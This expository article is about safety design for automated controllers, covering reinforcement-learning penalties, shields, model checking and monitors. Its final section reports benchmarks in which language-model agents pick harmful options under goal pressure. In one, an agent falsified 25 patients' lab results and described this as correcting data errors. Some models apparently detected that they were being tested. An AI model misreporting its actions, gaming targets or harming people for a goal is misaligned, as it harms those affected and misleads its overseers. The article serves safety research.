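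The case for a separate safety system is strongest in Tempe, where the car already had a second braking system and Uber had turned it off. San Francisco shows that a safeguard that works for each car separately can still fail when every car needs it at once. Waymo's remote workers acted as an additional check on the cars, but all the cars relied on the same group, and the power cut made them all need help at the same time. In the Cruise crash, a second system would have helped only if it had its own way of detecting a person under the car.

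None of this shows which design is safest overall, since we know about these cases only because they went badly. Suppose a one-second wait before braking prevents fifty minor rear-end collisions for every pedestrian death it contributes to. The death leads to a federal investigation and a public report, while the prevented collisions leave no record. Anyone who judged the wait from accident reports would see only the harm it did. Removing it would still be right in this example, because fifty minor collisions don't outweigh a life, but with different numbers the same reports could lead to the wrong decision.

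The same problem affects comparisons between the four views. No investigator would write up a weighted controller that shut off a laboratory's gas supply in time, or a constraint that stopped a car at a dark junction no ambulance needed to use. The cases also come from only three car companies and one grid, and each involved one design in one emergency. Nobody can rerun the Tempe crash on the road with a risk limit instead of the braking rule, or California's heatwave with different penalty prices.

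## What experiments show about penalties, constraints and priorities

In a simulator, researchers can replay the same near-collision thousands of times and change only the penalty to test whether a large enough penalty makes a controller safe. In theory, some finite penalty makes every optimal policy safe, as long as a safe policy exists and a few other conditions hold. But training may never find an optimal policy. The controller can get a higher total reward by violating safety limits if the penalty is too low, and it may learn to do nothing useful or fail to learn the task if the penalty is too high.

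The studies below use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives rewards and penalties, and changes its policy to increase the total. An episode is one attempt at the task. Because training involves chance, researchers repeat it from several random starting points and call each repetition a run.

### Estimating a sufficient penalty

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, wanted the program to work out the penalty for itself while it learned. They consider tasks in which reaching a goal or an unsafe state ends the episode, and propose this penalty for unsafe states:

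penalty = (highest reward − lowest reward) × *D* ÷ *C*

*D* is the longest average time that any policy takes to end an episode. *C* measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of ending safely. It is 1 when actions have predictable results and close to 0 when the outcome is mostly luck. The formula resembles the earlier bound for discounted costs, with *D* in place of 1/(1 − *g*) and *C* in place of *h*.

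In the simplest example, every move carries a penalty of 1, the goal is two moves away and an unsafe state is one move away. If entering the unsafe state carries the same penalty as any other move, the controller enters it, because reaching the goal would bring a total penalty of 2. If the penalty for entering the unsafe state is above 2, the controller goes to the goal. The formula also gives 2 as the threshold.

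Nangue Tasse and colleagues present the formula as the exact threshold, but a particular task may need a much smaller penalty. If reaching the goal in the example earned 10, the controller would go there without any penalty, but the formula would still set a penalty of 22. Read literally, their definition also makes *C* zero whenever two policies are equally safe, so it works only if the designer leaves out such pairs.

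Because *D* and *C* are hard to measure, the training program instead records the lowest and highest long-run values it has estimated for any state and sets the penalty to the difference. For example, if its estimates have ranged from −3 to 8, the penalty is 11. The penalty never shrinks, because new estimates can widen the recorded range but not narrow it.

The first experiment compared fixed penalties from 0 to 5 with an estimated penalty in a small grid with a patch of lava, where a quarter of moves went in a random direction. In results averaged over 70 runs, low penalties led to unsafe policies and high ones slowed learning, while the estimated penalty gave a good balance between safety and learning speed.

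In their main test, a simulated robot had to reach a goal among hazards, and hitting a hazard ended the episode. They ran each method ten times, comparing theirs with ordinary training and with two constrained methods whose limit was zero violations. In their plots, all three alternatives earned more reward but hit hazards much more often. They also tested a version in which episodes continued after a violation, so the theory behind the penalty no longer applied. With the full penalty imposed at every unsafe step, their method still had fewer violations than the others but struggled to earn reward.

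### A low and a high penalty on the same tasks

In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) trained controllers with a low and a high penalty and compared them with six others. In one task, a car follows a path that swings 2.5 metres to each side but must stay within 1.8 metres of the centre of its lane. In the other, a drone flies a vertical loop whose top is half a metre above a 3-metre ceiling. The researchers ran each method ten times and tested each trained controller in 1,000 episodes.

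Before every action, their own method simulates a backup policy, and a filter permits the action only if that policy could still bring the system into a small region where a simple controller is provably safe. The method therefore combines a barrier condition with the backup controller of the Simplex architecture. The errors in the table are distances from the desired path, averaged over the middle half of the runs.

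| Method | Car: error (m) | Car: safe episodes | Drone: error (m) | Drone: safe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low penalty | 0.53 | 1.8% | 1.00 | 47.3% |
| High penalty | 1.11 | 100% | 1.14 | 99.9% |
| Lagrange multiplier | 0.52 | 30.0% | 1.94 | 58.6% |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 2.51 | 64.2% | 10.62 | 70.0% |
| Barrier filter | 1.75 | 100% | 3.71 | 100% |
| Shield with a recovery policy | 0.68 | 97.8% | 1.99 | 100% |
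| Backup filter, hand-designed backup | 0.97 | 100% | 1.34 | 100% |
| Backup filter, learned backup | 0.53 | 100% | 0.59 | 100% |

A car that followed the path perfectly except where the lane limit stopped it would have an error of about 0.35 metres, and one that ignored the path and stayed in the middle of the lane would have an error of about 1.77 metres. Neither figure is from the paper. By comparison, the car with the high penalty had an error of 1.11 metres, so it was cautious but still useful. The barrier filter kept every episode safe, but its error of 1.75 metres was hardly better than ignoring the path.

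With the low penalty, the car left its lane in almost every episode, once by more than 8 metres, yet followed the path no better than the best safe method. The high penalty seems a good choice for the drone, since it more than doubled the share of safe episodes and raised the error by 14% compared with the low penalty. It was also safer than both constrained methods in both tasks, and more accurate than either in the drone task. In the car task, the multiplier method followed the path more closely than the high penalty did, but only 30% of its episodes were safe.

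That supports defenders of a single utility function, but the high penalty's safety has only been tested, whereas the backup filter's has been proven, assuming the program knows exactly how the car or drone moves. Even if all 10,000 of the car's test episodes were independent, a perfect score would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about one in 3,300 at the 95% confidence level. The episodes came from only ten trained controllers, so the real uncertainty is larger.

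Yun and colleagues also tested how much the drone's controller depended on the filter. When they removed the filter after training, no episode was safe. When they trained without it and added it afterwards, every episode was safe but the errors were 41% to 45% larger. Training with the filter improves performance, but it can produce a controller that is unsafe without it. This matters for the case for separate protection, which rests on the assumption that the safety system will rarely have to act.

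### When limits make a robot too cautious

The multiplier method was often unsafe in both of those tasks. Wagner and colleagues explain that when the limit on harm is zero, the multiplier can never decrease, because harm can't fall below zero. If the multiplier starts low, the policy may remain unsafe for a long time, and if it gets too high, the policy stays too cautious.

They compared their own method, SB-TRPO, with ten constrained methods on seven simulated tasks, using five runs each and a limit of zero. The table shows results for five of the methods on a task where a robot drives to goals among hazards.

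| Method | Episodes without a violation | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| CUP | 15% | 7.2 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 47% | 2.8 |
| SB-TRPO | 68% | 2.4 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 79% | 0.11 |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 86% | −1.5 |

The robot earns reward for moving towards its goals, so a negative total means roughly that it spent its time moving away from them. In this table, every gain in safety comes with a loss of reward. None of the five methods came close to the target of zero violations.

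Allowing more harm didn't help much either. When the researchers raised the other methods' harm limit from 0 to 15, they became less safe on the easier tasks without earning much more. On the harder tasks, these methods earned modestly more but were clearly less safe.

SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve a set fraction of the possible safety gain. Raising this fraction from 0.6 to 0.9 gave more safe episodes and less reward, and the tradeoff was almost linear. Because training stops after a fixed time, the fraction works in practice much like a safety weight. Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards when deploying a controller trained this way.

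### Why one robot arm collided every time

A penalty can also fail because of when scoring stops. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (Hao, 2026) trained a simulated robot arm to reach a target beyond two pillars. At each step, the arm loses points equal to its distance from the target in metres, plus another 0.05. It gains 5 points for reaching the target and loses 0.2 for each step inside a pillar. An episode lasts at most 100 steps.

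In preliminary runs, where a collision ended the episode, the arm trained without an extra safety term ended up colliding in every episode. Hao describes this as a failure to learn and didn't test the cause, but the rewards may explain it. The following estimate assumes the preliminary runs used the same rewards.

An untrained arm that wanders about 0.3 metres from the target loses 0.35 per step. Over 100 steps, with the study's discount factor of 0.99, the total loss is about 22. An arm that hits a pillar on its third step loses only about 1.2, because the collision stops further losses. Until the arm has learned to reach the target, colliding early gives the best result of anything it has tried.

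Reaching the target was a better policy than colliding. In the main experiment, trained arms reached it in about ten steps and earned 3.3 on average. But an arm that always crashes early never gets far enough to learn this. Under these assumptions, the penalty would have to be about 22, more than a hundred times its actual value, for wandering to be as good as crashing.

The shortcut in *ROSARL* would probably remove this incentive. If the program's estimates ranged from −22 for wandering to 5 for arriving, it would set the penalty at 27. The small example in that paper has the same incentive, since its controller enters the unsafe state to avoid losing reward on further moves.

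A ventilation controller could have the same problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that the laboratory's simulator stops whenever someone is injured, and that running the laboratory costs 20 per step for 1,000 steps. Without discounting, an injury at the start avoids almost 20,000 in later costs. If the safety weight were 5,000 per injury, the controller would score better by injuring someone immediately. To prevent this, the designers could let the simulation continue after an injury, or charge the remaining running costs when it stops.

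Hao chose to let the episode continue, with the arm passing through the pillar. The arm can then no longer escape further penalties by colliding and ending the episode, but the collision penalty is still low. At 0.3 metres from the target, one extra step to go around a pillar incurs a penalty of about 0.35, while one step inside it adds only 0.2, so cutting through can result in a lower total penalty.

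### Larger penalties and safety margins

Raising the penalty should fix that, and Hao tried values 25 and 50 times as large. He also tried a penalty that starts 80 millimetres from a pillar and rises as the arm gets closer. He trained all the arms with pillars of 30 millimetres radius, then tested them with thicker pillars without giving the arms any information about the change.

| Reward | Runs | Gap left at the training size | Safe success, 30 mm pillars | Safe success, 55 mm pillars |
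|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 0.2 | 30 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 9.5% |
| Penalty of 5 | 10 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 8.8% |
| Penalty of 10 | 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 18.0% |
| Penalty of 0.2 and proximity charge | 30 | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 89.4% |

Safe success means reaching the target without touching a pillar. With the pillars used in training, the arms with and without the proximity charge had about the same rate of safe success, and the difference was not statistically significant. With the thickest pillars, the arms without the charge almost always failed, even at 25 times the original penalty.

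A collision penalty is the same whether the arm clears the pillar by one millimetre or ten centimetres. Time is also penalised, so the arm learns the shortest path that just misses the pillar. Raising the collision penalty makes touching the pillar worse but gives the arm no direct reason to keep further away. The proximity penalty does, but it makes the arm's path about 19% longer.

This experimental result resembles the case of the laboratory weight that worked at every routine alarm. An engineer who tested only with the original pillars would have had no reason to prefer the proximity penalty, and might have rejected it because it made the path longer.

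Without the proximity charge, even arms that could observe the pillars collided in 83.1% of episodes at the largest size. Hao suggests that a penalty of 0.2 was too small to make a detour worthwhile, though he didn't test this either.

The proximity penalty can be too strong. In a ten-run comparison, doubling it reduced collisions with the thickest pillars from 5.8% to 1.4%, but three of the ten arms never learned to reach the target. Safe success with the original pillars fell from 95.2% to 55.6%, a decline that collision rates alone would not show.

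### Adding a shield to a controller trained with penalties

*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) adds a shield to a controller trained with a penalty on harm. After training, the controller adapts by using what happened in earlier episodes, while its parameters stay fixed. The shield tracks a harm budget and estimates how much future harm each action would lead to. If the estimate exceeds the remaining budget, the shield multiplies the action's weight by *e* to the power of minus the excess, which makes the action less likely.

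For example, suppose the remaining budget is 3, three actions have estimated harms of 2, 4 and 6, and the controller would choose them with probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%. The shield leaves the first probability unchanged and multiplies the others by 0.37 and 0.05. After rescaling, the probabilities are about 60%, 33% and 7%. The controller can still choose an action that exceeds the budget, so this shield is less strict than those described earlier.

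Across 100 test tasks in each of five settings, the shield usually increased reward and reduced harm. In a room with hidden obstacles, average reward rose from 0.62 to 0.90 and average harm fell from 1.66 to 0.87. For a simulated four-legged robot with a speed limit, reward rose from 248 to 324 and harm fell from 1.34 to 0.34.

A two-legged robot called HalfCheetah was the exception. Its harm fell from 1.84 to 0.35, but its reward also fell, from 253 to 154. Kwon and colleagues think the reward may have fallen because their model predicted this robot's movements least accurately, which made the shield too cautious. The budget was hardest to keep when it was close to zero, since a small error in the estimate can then break it.

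### Where the results conflict

Constrained Policy Optimization performed very differently across studies. With a limit of zero, it often hit hazards and earned high rewards in Nangue Tasse and colleagues' test, but it was the safest of the five methods in Wagner and colleagues' table and earned a negative reward there. In the car and drone tasks, it was neither safe nor accurate.

One possible explanation for the first two results is that a collision ended the episode in the earlier test, so a robot could commit at most one violation per episode. In the later test, violations could accumulate, which would make the method more cautious. The later task also had more hazards. No one has tested which difference matters, but a company should be wary of choosing a method based on one benchmark.

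A high penalty worked well for the car and drone, but raising the penalty hardly helped the robot arm. This may be because the car and drone faced the same limits in testing as in training, while the arm faced thicker pillars in testing. With the original pillars, a penalty of 10 reduced the arm's collisions from 6.5% to 1.0%. The two studies suggest that a high penalty can teach a controller to respect a boundary it has trained with, but can't be relied on to leave a margin in case the boundary moves. Each study tried only a few penalty values, so a better one may exist.

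In all five studies, the researchers' own method performed well. This is common in research on new methods and doesn't mean the comparisons were unfair, but researchers usually know best how to tune their own method. None of the five studies included a controller that gives safety strict priority. The main evidence on such controllers is still the simulated junction described earlier, where ranked objectives did not prevent collisions in dense traffic.

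### From simulators to emergencies

Energy and disruption hardly appear in these experiments. The car's reward weights sideways error at 50 and acceleration and steering effort at 0.05 each, after scaling, so saving effort almost never competes with safety. The robot arm's penalty for each step is closer to a real resource term, because it discourages taking longer. The results are therefore better evidence of how controllers learn to avoid harm than of how they would weigh safety against electricity costs.

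The test with thicker pillars comes closest to an emergency, because conditions changed after training and the controller received no information about the change. But only one quantity changed, by a known amount, in one task. The simulated arm passed through pillars without damage, and the program checked only the tip of the arm for collisions. Hao makes no claim about safety outside the simulator.

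The controller with the budget shield was also tested in unfamiliar layouts, with obstacles near the edges of the room instead of the centre. In two of these settings, it did more harm at first than the same controller without the shield, and became safer only from the second or third episode. In a building with a gas leak, there is only one episode, so the later improvement would not help.

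## How to check that safety is not overridden

A controller cannot retry its response to a real gas leak, so its designers have to find its bad decisions beforehand. They can start with checks that need only the utility function and some arithmetic, then use a simulator or a working building for the rest. The laboratory figures below are again invented.

### Required decisions and weight intervals

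The designer lists decisions the controller must make and finds the weights that produce all of them. Suppose the laboratory's manager requires two. At a routine alarm, with a 5% chance of a real leak, the controller must boost the exhaust, which requires a safety weight between 3,750 and 200,000. In a confirmed leak it must evacuate, which requires a weight above 10,000. Any weight between 10,000 and 200,000 meets both requirements. The weight of 5,000 that looked sensible on ordinary days is too low to make the controller evacuate in a confirmed leak.

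The designer can then check how far conditions can change before the routine decision changes. If electricity costs *e* times its normal price, the controller carries on instead of boosting when *e* is above (0.08*w* − 100)/200. This formula gives the earlier limits of 1.5 for a weight of 5,000 and 19.5 for 50,000. Boosting also uses more electricity than evacuating, so at very high weights a price rise can make the controller evacuate at a routine alarm. This happens when *e* is above (3,900 − 0.019*w*)/100, which is only 2.9 for a weight of 190,000. The two limits are equal at a weight of about 67,000, where the price can rise 26-fold before the decision changes. A designer with no other reason to pick a number from the interval could start there.

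Sometimes no safety weight meets all the manager's requirements. Suppose the manager wants the controller to carry on when the chance of a leak is 1% and to evacuate when it is 20%. The first requires a safety weight below 18,750 and the second requires one above 50,000. Changing the safety weight moves the probability thresholds for boosting and evacuating by the same factor, so the evacuation threshold is always about 53 times the boosting threshold. If the weight on a person-hour were cut from 10 to 2, any safety weight between about 8,950 and 13,750 would meet both requirements. But an hour of somebody's time would then be worth 30 cents, so the manager would do better to reconsider the requirements or the form of the function.

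Cetiner and colleagues proposed a scan for their reactor supervisor that would apply this check to all nine weights at once, taking the required decisions from an existing operating procedure. Only the ratios between weights matter, so one weight can be fixed, and trying ten values for each of the other eight gives 100 million combinations. Each required decision is a linear inequality in the weights, so a linear program, a standard method for handling many such inequalities together, would be faster. It could also prove that no combination works, whereas a scan might miss a narrow range of weights that does.

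Passing the check shows only that the weights are right for the listed cases, and an operating procedure lists the faults its writers expected. A scan over weights can also miss a fault elsewhere in the utility function, such as the capped safety scale that made the controller turn its fans down as a leak became more certain.

### Ordering tests and indifference points

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) proposed eight sanity checks for reward functions, which are the utility functions used in reinforcement learning. Two of the checks turn a function's numbers into statements that a non-engineer can judge. The researchers surveyed 19 papers on self-driving cars and studied ten closely, nine of which gave enough detail to apply these two checks.

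An ordering test checks whether a function ranks two outcomes correctly when it is obvious which is better. For example, a car that stays parked should score higher than one that drives normally until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine functions scored the crash higher. This can happen if the reward for completing half the trip is larger than the penalty for crashing.

A function can pass that test and still accept far too much risk, so the researchers also calculated indifference points. Here that means the chance *p* of a successful trip at which driving and staying parked have equal expected utility:

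*U*(parked) = *p* × *U*(successful trip) + (1 − *p*) × *U*(crash)

They converted it into a distance:

kilometres per collision = (*p*/(1 − *p*) + 0.5) × length of trip

The fraction is the number of successful trips for each crash, and the 0.5 adds the half-trip before the crash. Suppose (with invented scores) that a 10-kilometre trip scores 10 if it succeeds, 0 if the car stays parked and −90 if it crashes. Then *p* is 0.9, and driving has a higher expected score than parking if the car averages more than 95 kilometres between crashes. To raise that threshold to a million kilometres, the designer would have to score a crash at about −1,000,000.

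Under all nine functions, a car could drive less safely than a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17 and still be acceptable. Knox and colleagues estimated that driver's crash rate roughly, by multiplying the age group's rate by 37. The roughness matters little, because a car could crash 2,000 times as often as that driver and still pass under even the strictest function. One of the nine functions was for a racing game, which real-world standards don't fit. The calculation also leaves out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training.

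A realistic crash penalty could teach an untrained car never to move, and the experiments in the last section give some support to this concern. The researchers say the designer can start training with a smaller penalty and raise it to its true value as the car's driving improves.

Newer functions can fail too. In Hao's 2026 robot-arm study, an arm that stood still 0.3 metres from its target would lose 35 points over 100 steps, ignoring discounting. An arm that reached the target in ten steps, but spent three of them inside a pillar, would gain about 2.7. Even with the larger penalty of 10 for each step inside a pillar, it would lose only about 27, so the collision still scores higher than standing still. (This calculation is not Hao's.) This flaw does no damage in a simulator where arms pass through pillars, but nobody should use those rewards on a real arm without changing them.

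In the laboratory, a weight of 5,000 passes a simple ordering test, because a needless evacuation lowers utility by 4,120 and carrying on with one certain injury lowers it by 5,020. But calculating the indifference point between boosting and evacuating reveals the fault described earlier, because the point is above 1 and the controller therefore never evacuates.

Knox and colleagues also recommend looking for missing attributes, outcomes that the function counts twice, and rewards that encourage a way of driving instead of a result. They found rewards of this last kind in at least 13 of the 19 papers. One penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably. All eight teams that described their design process said they had adjusted their functions by trial and error until the car drove well enough.

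Both tests examine the utility function, not the trained controller, which may have learned something else. They also require someone to specify how much risk is acceptable.

### Searching for the worst case

So far the designer has had to think of each situation. A search program can look for others. The designer gives it a range for every condition, and it looks for the state with the most avoidable harm:

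avoidable harm = expected harm of the chosen action − lowest expected harm of any available action

For the laboratory controller with a weight of 50,000, the worst state at the normal electricity price is an alarm with just under a 20% chance of being real. The controller boosts the exhaust instead of evacuating, which leaves 0.076 avoidable injuries. If the search may also raise the price to 40 times normal, it finds a worse state, in which the chance of a leak is 8% and the controller carries on without even boosting the fans. That leaves 0.16 avoidable injuries. A designer who had tested only the 5% alarm and the confirmed leak at normal prices would not have seen this.

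Somebody still has to judge each result, because a function that trades harm against resources always leaves some avoidable harm somewhere. At the higher price, evacuating in that worst state would add 8,000 in energy and disruption. That is 50,000 per injury prevented, which is exactly the weight the function gives to an injury.

To check a suspicious past run, Knox and colleagues suggest making the smallest change that removes the unwanted behaviour, then scoring both versions with the utility function. If the original scores higher, the function probably encourages the behaviour.

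The search should cover sequences of actions as well as single states. The controller that kept its backup battery almost empty had let it run down gradually, on ordinary days. A program that checked one state at a time might assume the battery was full, but one that followed the controller's actions from an ordinary morning would eventually reach a gas alarm during a power cut with a flat battery.

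Any bad state the search finds is a definite fault, at least in the simulator. Finding none is much weaker evidence, since the search may have stopped before it reached the worst state.

### Probabilistic model checking

A model checker can give assurance that a search can't, because it calculates the probability of a failure over every path that a model of the system allows. The designer first fixes the controller's policy, so that each state leads to the next with known probabilities. The designer also writes the requirement in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time in which F means "at some point" and G means "always".

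For the laboratory, one requirement might be that the chance of gas passing the toxic limit in an occupied room within 60 minutes is at most 0.1%:

P≤0.001 [ F≤60 (gas above limit ∧ room occupied) ]

Another might be that an evacuation always starts within two minutes of a confirmed leak:

G (leak confirmed → F≤2 evacuation started)

If the model includes the electricity price, the second requirement has to hold at every price, so the checker would catch a controller that puts energy ahead of safety only at some prices.

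The calculation works backwards from the failure. Suppose a leak has a 0.01% chance of starting in any minute. Once there is a leak, each minute brings a 70% chance that the controller clears it, a 20% chance that it continues, and a 10% chance that the gas passes the limit in an occupied room. Starting from a leak, the chance of failure is 10% within one minute and 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.10, or 12%, within two. Repeating this step 60 times from clean air gives about 0.07% for an hour, so the controller meets the requirement. Over a day the chance is about 1.8%, so the same policy would fail a limit of 1% per day.

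The result is exact for the model, but the model can be wrong. If leaks start twice as often as the designer assumed, the chance of failure in an hour roughly doubles and the controller exceeds its failure limit. Large models are also hard to check. Twenty sensors with ten possible readings each have 10²⁰ combinations, too many to list, so engineers have to simplify the model and then show that the simplification has not removed any dangerous cases.

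### Monitors and logs

Once the controller is running, a monitor can compare its actions with the same written requirements. Unlike a shield, which blocks unsafe actions, a monitor may only raise an alarm or keep a record. Some researchers combine monitoring and shielding with model checking. *Pro2Guard* (2025), cited in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), uses model checking to enforce safety rules on AI agents while they operate.

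*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) builds monitors from temporal formulas for use in training. Each monitor scores how well the system meets a formula, from 0 to 1, instead of only reporting success or failure. For a cart that balances a pole, "balanced" falls from 1 when the pole is upright to 0 at a tilt of about 12 degrees. A formula that begins with "always" takes the lowest score so far. If a laboratory monitor scored the air at (50 − gas concentration)/50, readings of 10, 20 and 45 parts per million would score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1. The formula's score would then be 0.1, although the average is 0.5.

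When the controller violates a safety formula, the monitor replaces every later reward with a fixed value of zero or less, so good work afterwards can't make up for the violation. Results were mixed on three small grid puzzles designed to test safety. Compared with the puzzles' original rewards, monitors led to lower average task completion during training in two puzzles (77% against 97% and 29% against 61%) and slightly higher completion in the third (53% against 50%).

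A designer who borrows this rule for a ventilation controller should not set the fixed value at zero. The controller's resource terms only subtract from utility, so a violation would raise utility to zero for the rest of the episode, however much electricity the controller used. The fixed value has to be lower than the utility of the worst ordinary step. Even then, a second injury would not increase the penalty, so after the first the controller would have no incentive to prevent further injuries.

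A log can show when the controller has given up some safety to save energy or avoid disruption. At each decision, the program records the action it chose, the action with the least expected harm, and the difference between them in harm and resources. With a weight of 50,000, the entry for a routine alarm would show that the controller boosted the exhaust, saved 3,800 and left 0.019 expected avoidable injuries. After 100 such alarms, the totals would be 380,000 saved and 1.9 expected avoidable injuries, which a manager may find harder to accept than any single entry. Because evacuating is nearly always the safest action, almost every decision would appear in the log, so it helps to sort the entries by avoidable harm.

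The log can also be used to test the controller's estimates. By those estimates, boosting at 100 routine alarms should lead to about two injuries. If eight people have been hurt, the estimates are probably too low, and adjusting the weight would not fix them. But a blocked sensor would corrupt both the log and the controller's estimates, so the monitor needs its own sensor.

### Systems with no written weights

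A language model that runs equipment or makes business decisions has no safety weight to inspect, so testers have to infer its priorities from its choices. But according to *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026), ordinary benchmarks count a task as a success however the agent completed it, so an unsafe shortcut scores as well as a safe method.

*ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) gave models a business goal and a choice between an option that achieved it but harmed people and a harmless option that did worse on the goal. The harms included minor injuries, temporary illness and fraud. A control set offered the same kind of choice, but the harmful option damaged only cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture. The benchmark has 1,428 scenarios with harm to people and 1,012 with harm to objects. In a further test, the researchers told the models that nothing mattered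 except achieving their goal.

| Model | Avoided harming people | Reached the goal when only objects suffered | Avoided harming people when told only the goal mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-32B | 21% | 97% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 97% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 85% | 1% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 87% | 44% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 13% | 90% |

Claude Sonnet 4 behaved somewhat like a controller that gives safety strict priority but also protects the furniture. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best balance of the models tested, but one added instruction removed almost all its caution. The models' ratings of which option was more harmful were close to those of human judges, so a model that chose the harmful option could generally identify it as harmful.

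*ResponsibleRobotBench* (2025) reports a similar gap in robot planning. Two models had to cut fruit near a person's hand. In all 100 attempts, both identified the danger to the person but cut anyway, without asking for the hand to be moved.

The *ManagerBench* results date from August and September 2025. The revised version of *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) includes models from 2026. In this test, agents act on files in a simulated workplace instead of choosing between two answers. In one of its 40 scenarios, an agent has to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 patients on file qualify. One model rewrote the laboratory results of the other 25 and described this as correcting data errors.

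Claude Opus 4.7 committed no serious violations in 80 runs. GPT-5.5 committed them in 21% of its runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 44% and Grok 4.20 in 63%. Nine of the 12 models had rates of 25% or more. GPT-5.5 broke the rules in 18% of runs when ordered to hit the target and in 25% when the target was only mentioned, so an order did not always make violations more common. Newer models were not reliably safer than their predecessors, since the rate rose in four product families and fell in five. Li and colleagues calculate that a perfect record on 40 scenarios is consistent with failure in up to 8.8% of scenarios, and they warn against reading any of these rates as the frequency of violations in real use.

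Two other tests resemble the gas alarm more closely. In *Before We Trust Them*, Han, Seo and colleagues (2026) asked models which way to go in a burning building. In the harder version, the prompt also mentioned important thesis documents elsewhere in the building. In 100 attempts each, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the exit, and GPT-4o did so 98 times. The newer Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it only 67 times, and sent people to the documents 32 times and to a server room once.

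Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, built 12,279 robot tasks in which a program can check every plan for danger. For example, a robot told to put down a knife when a child is nearby can leave it on the table or take a few more steps and shut it in a drawer. They tested 23 models on 1,044 of the harder tasks. Gemini 3 Pro Preview failed to produce a working plan for only 0.4% of them, but more than a quarter of its plans were dangerous. The safest model, GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, still produced a dangerous plan in almost one task in five. Models tended to miss the danger more often when the safe plan required more extra steps. They seem to put saving effort ahead of safety, though they may not have thought of the longer plan, since nobody had told them which actions were dangerous.

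A designer could find an agent's indifference point in the same way. Suppose the agent runs the laboratory's ventilation, and the designer describes the same alarm to it many times with different chances of a real leak. If the agent starts evacuating at 20%, it behaves like a controller with a safety weight of 50,000. The designer then adds a sentence about keeping within the energy budget. If the agent now waits until 60%, its implied weight has dropped to about 16,700, whereas a written weight would not change with the wording of an instruction.

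These tests all have limits. The *ManagerBench* scenarios are invented and offer only two options, so a model can't propose a better one. Some models' answers suggested that they had detected the test, and they might act differently in a real building. Short tests may also miss gradual changes. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) found violations in every model across 828 cases of economic decisions, and reports that agents that follow the rules at first may stop doing so under sustained pressure.

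Designers can still put a program with written limits between the model and the equipment. *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning* (2026) describes one that scores each instruction to a robot on three kinds of risk and combines the scores in a weighted sum. An instruction that scores 0.9 on one risk and zero on the others totals only 0.36, and by that total alone the program would just ask the user to clarify. The program rejects the instruction because it checks each score against its own ceiling before adding them.

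*Grounded, Compute-Efficient LLM Policy Agents for Energy-Poverty Equity* (2026) tested a similar arrangement in a simulated local electricity market run by language models. When the models controlled the grid directly, there were 55 violations of its voltage and power-line limits. There were no violations when a program checked the models' decisions and adjusted any that would break a limit, but the program had to curtail power at points on the grid for a total of 128 hours.
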